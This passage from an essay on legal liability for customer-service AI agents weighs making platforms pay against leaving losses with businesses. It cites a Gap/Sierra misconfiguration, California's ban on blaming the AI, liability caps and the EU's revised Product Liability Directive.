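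Making platforms pay has drawbacks too. Platforms might raise prices or turn away businesses that seem risky, as Meta already does with whole sectors. A shop guaranteed a refund by its platform might also stop testing its agent. In Gap's case, Sierra blamed a misconfigured setting but didn't say whose staff had made the mistake. In cases like that, the two companies could spend more arguing over who was at fault than the error cost.

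These arguments concern two different claims, so they conflict less than they seem to. The customer should be able to recover the whole loss from the business without having to work out what went wrong. The business should then be able to recover from the platform when the cause was something only the platform could see or change. California's ban on blaming the AI fits this approach, since it covers developers as well as users and still lets a defendant show that someone else was at fault. Capping the platform's liability at one year's fees works against it, especially for small businesses, which pay the least in fees and are least able to inspect the system.

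From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will treat software as a product, so people can claim compensation from its manufacturer for injury, damaged property or destroyed data without proving negligence. It won't cover purely financial losses, such as a refund that never arrived.
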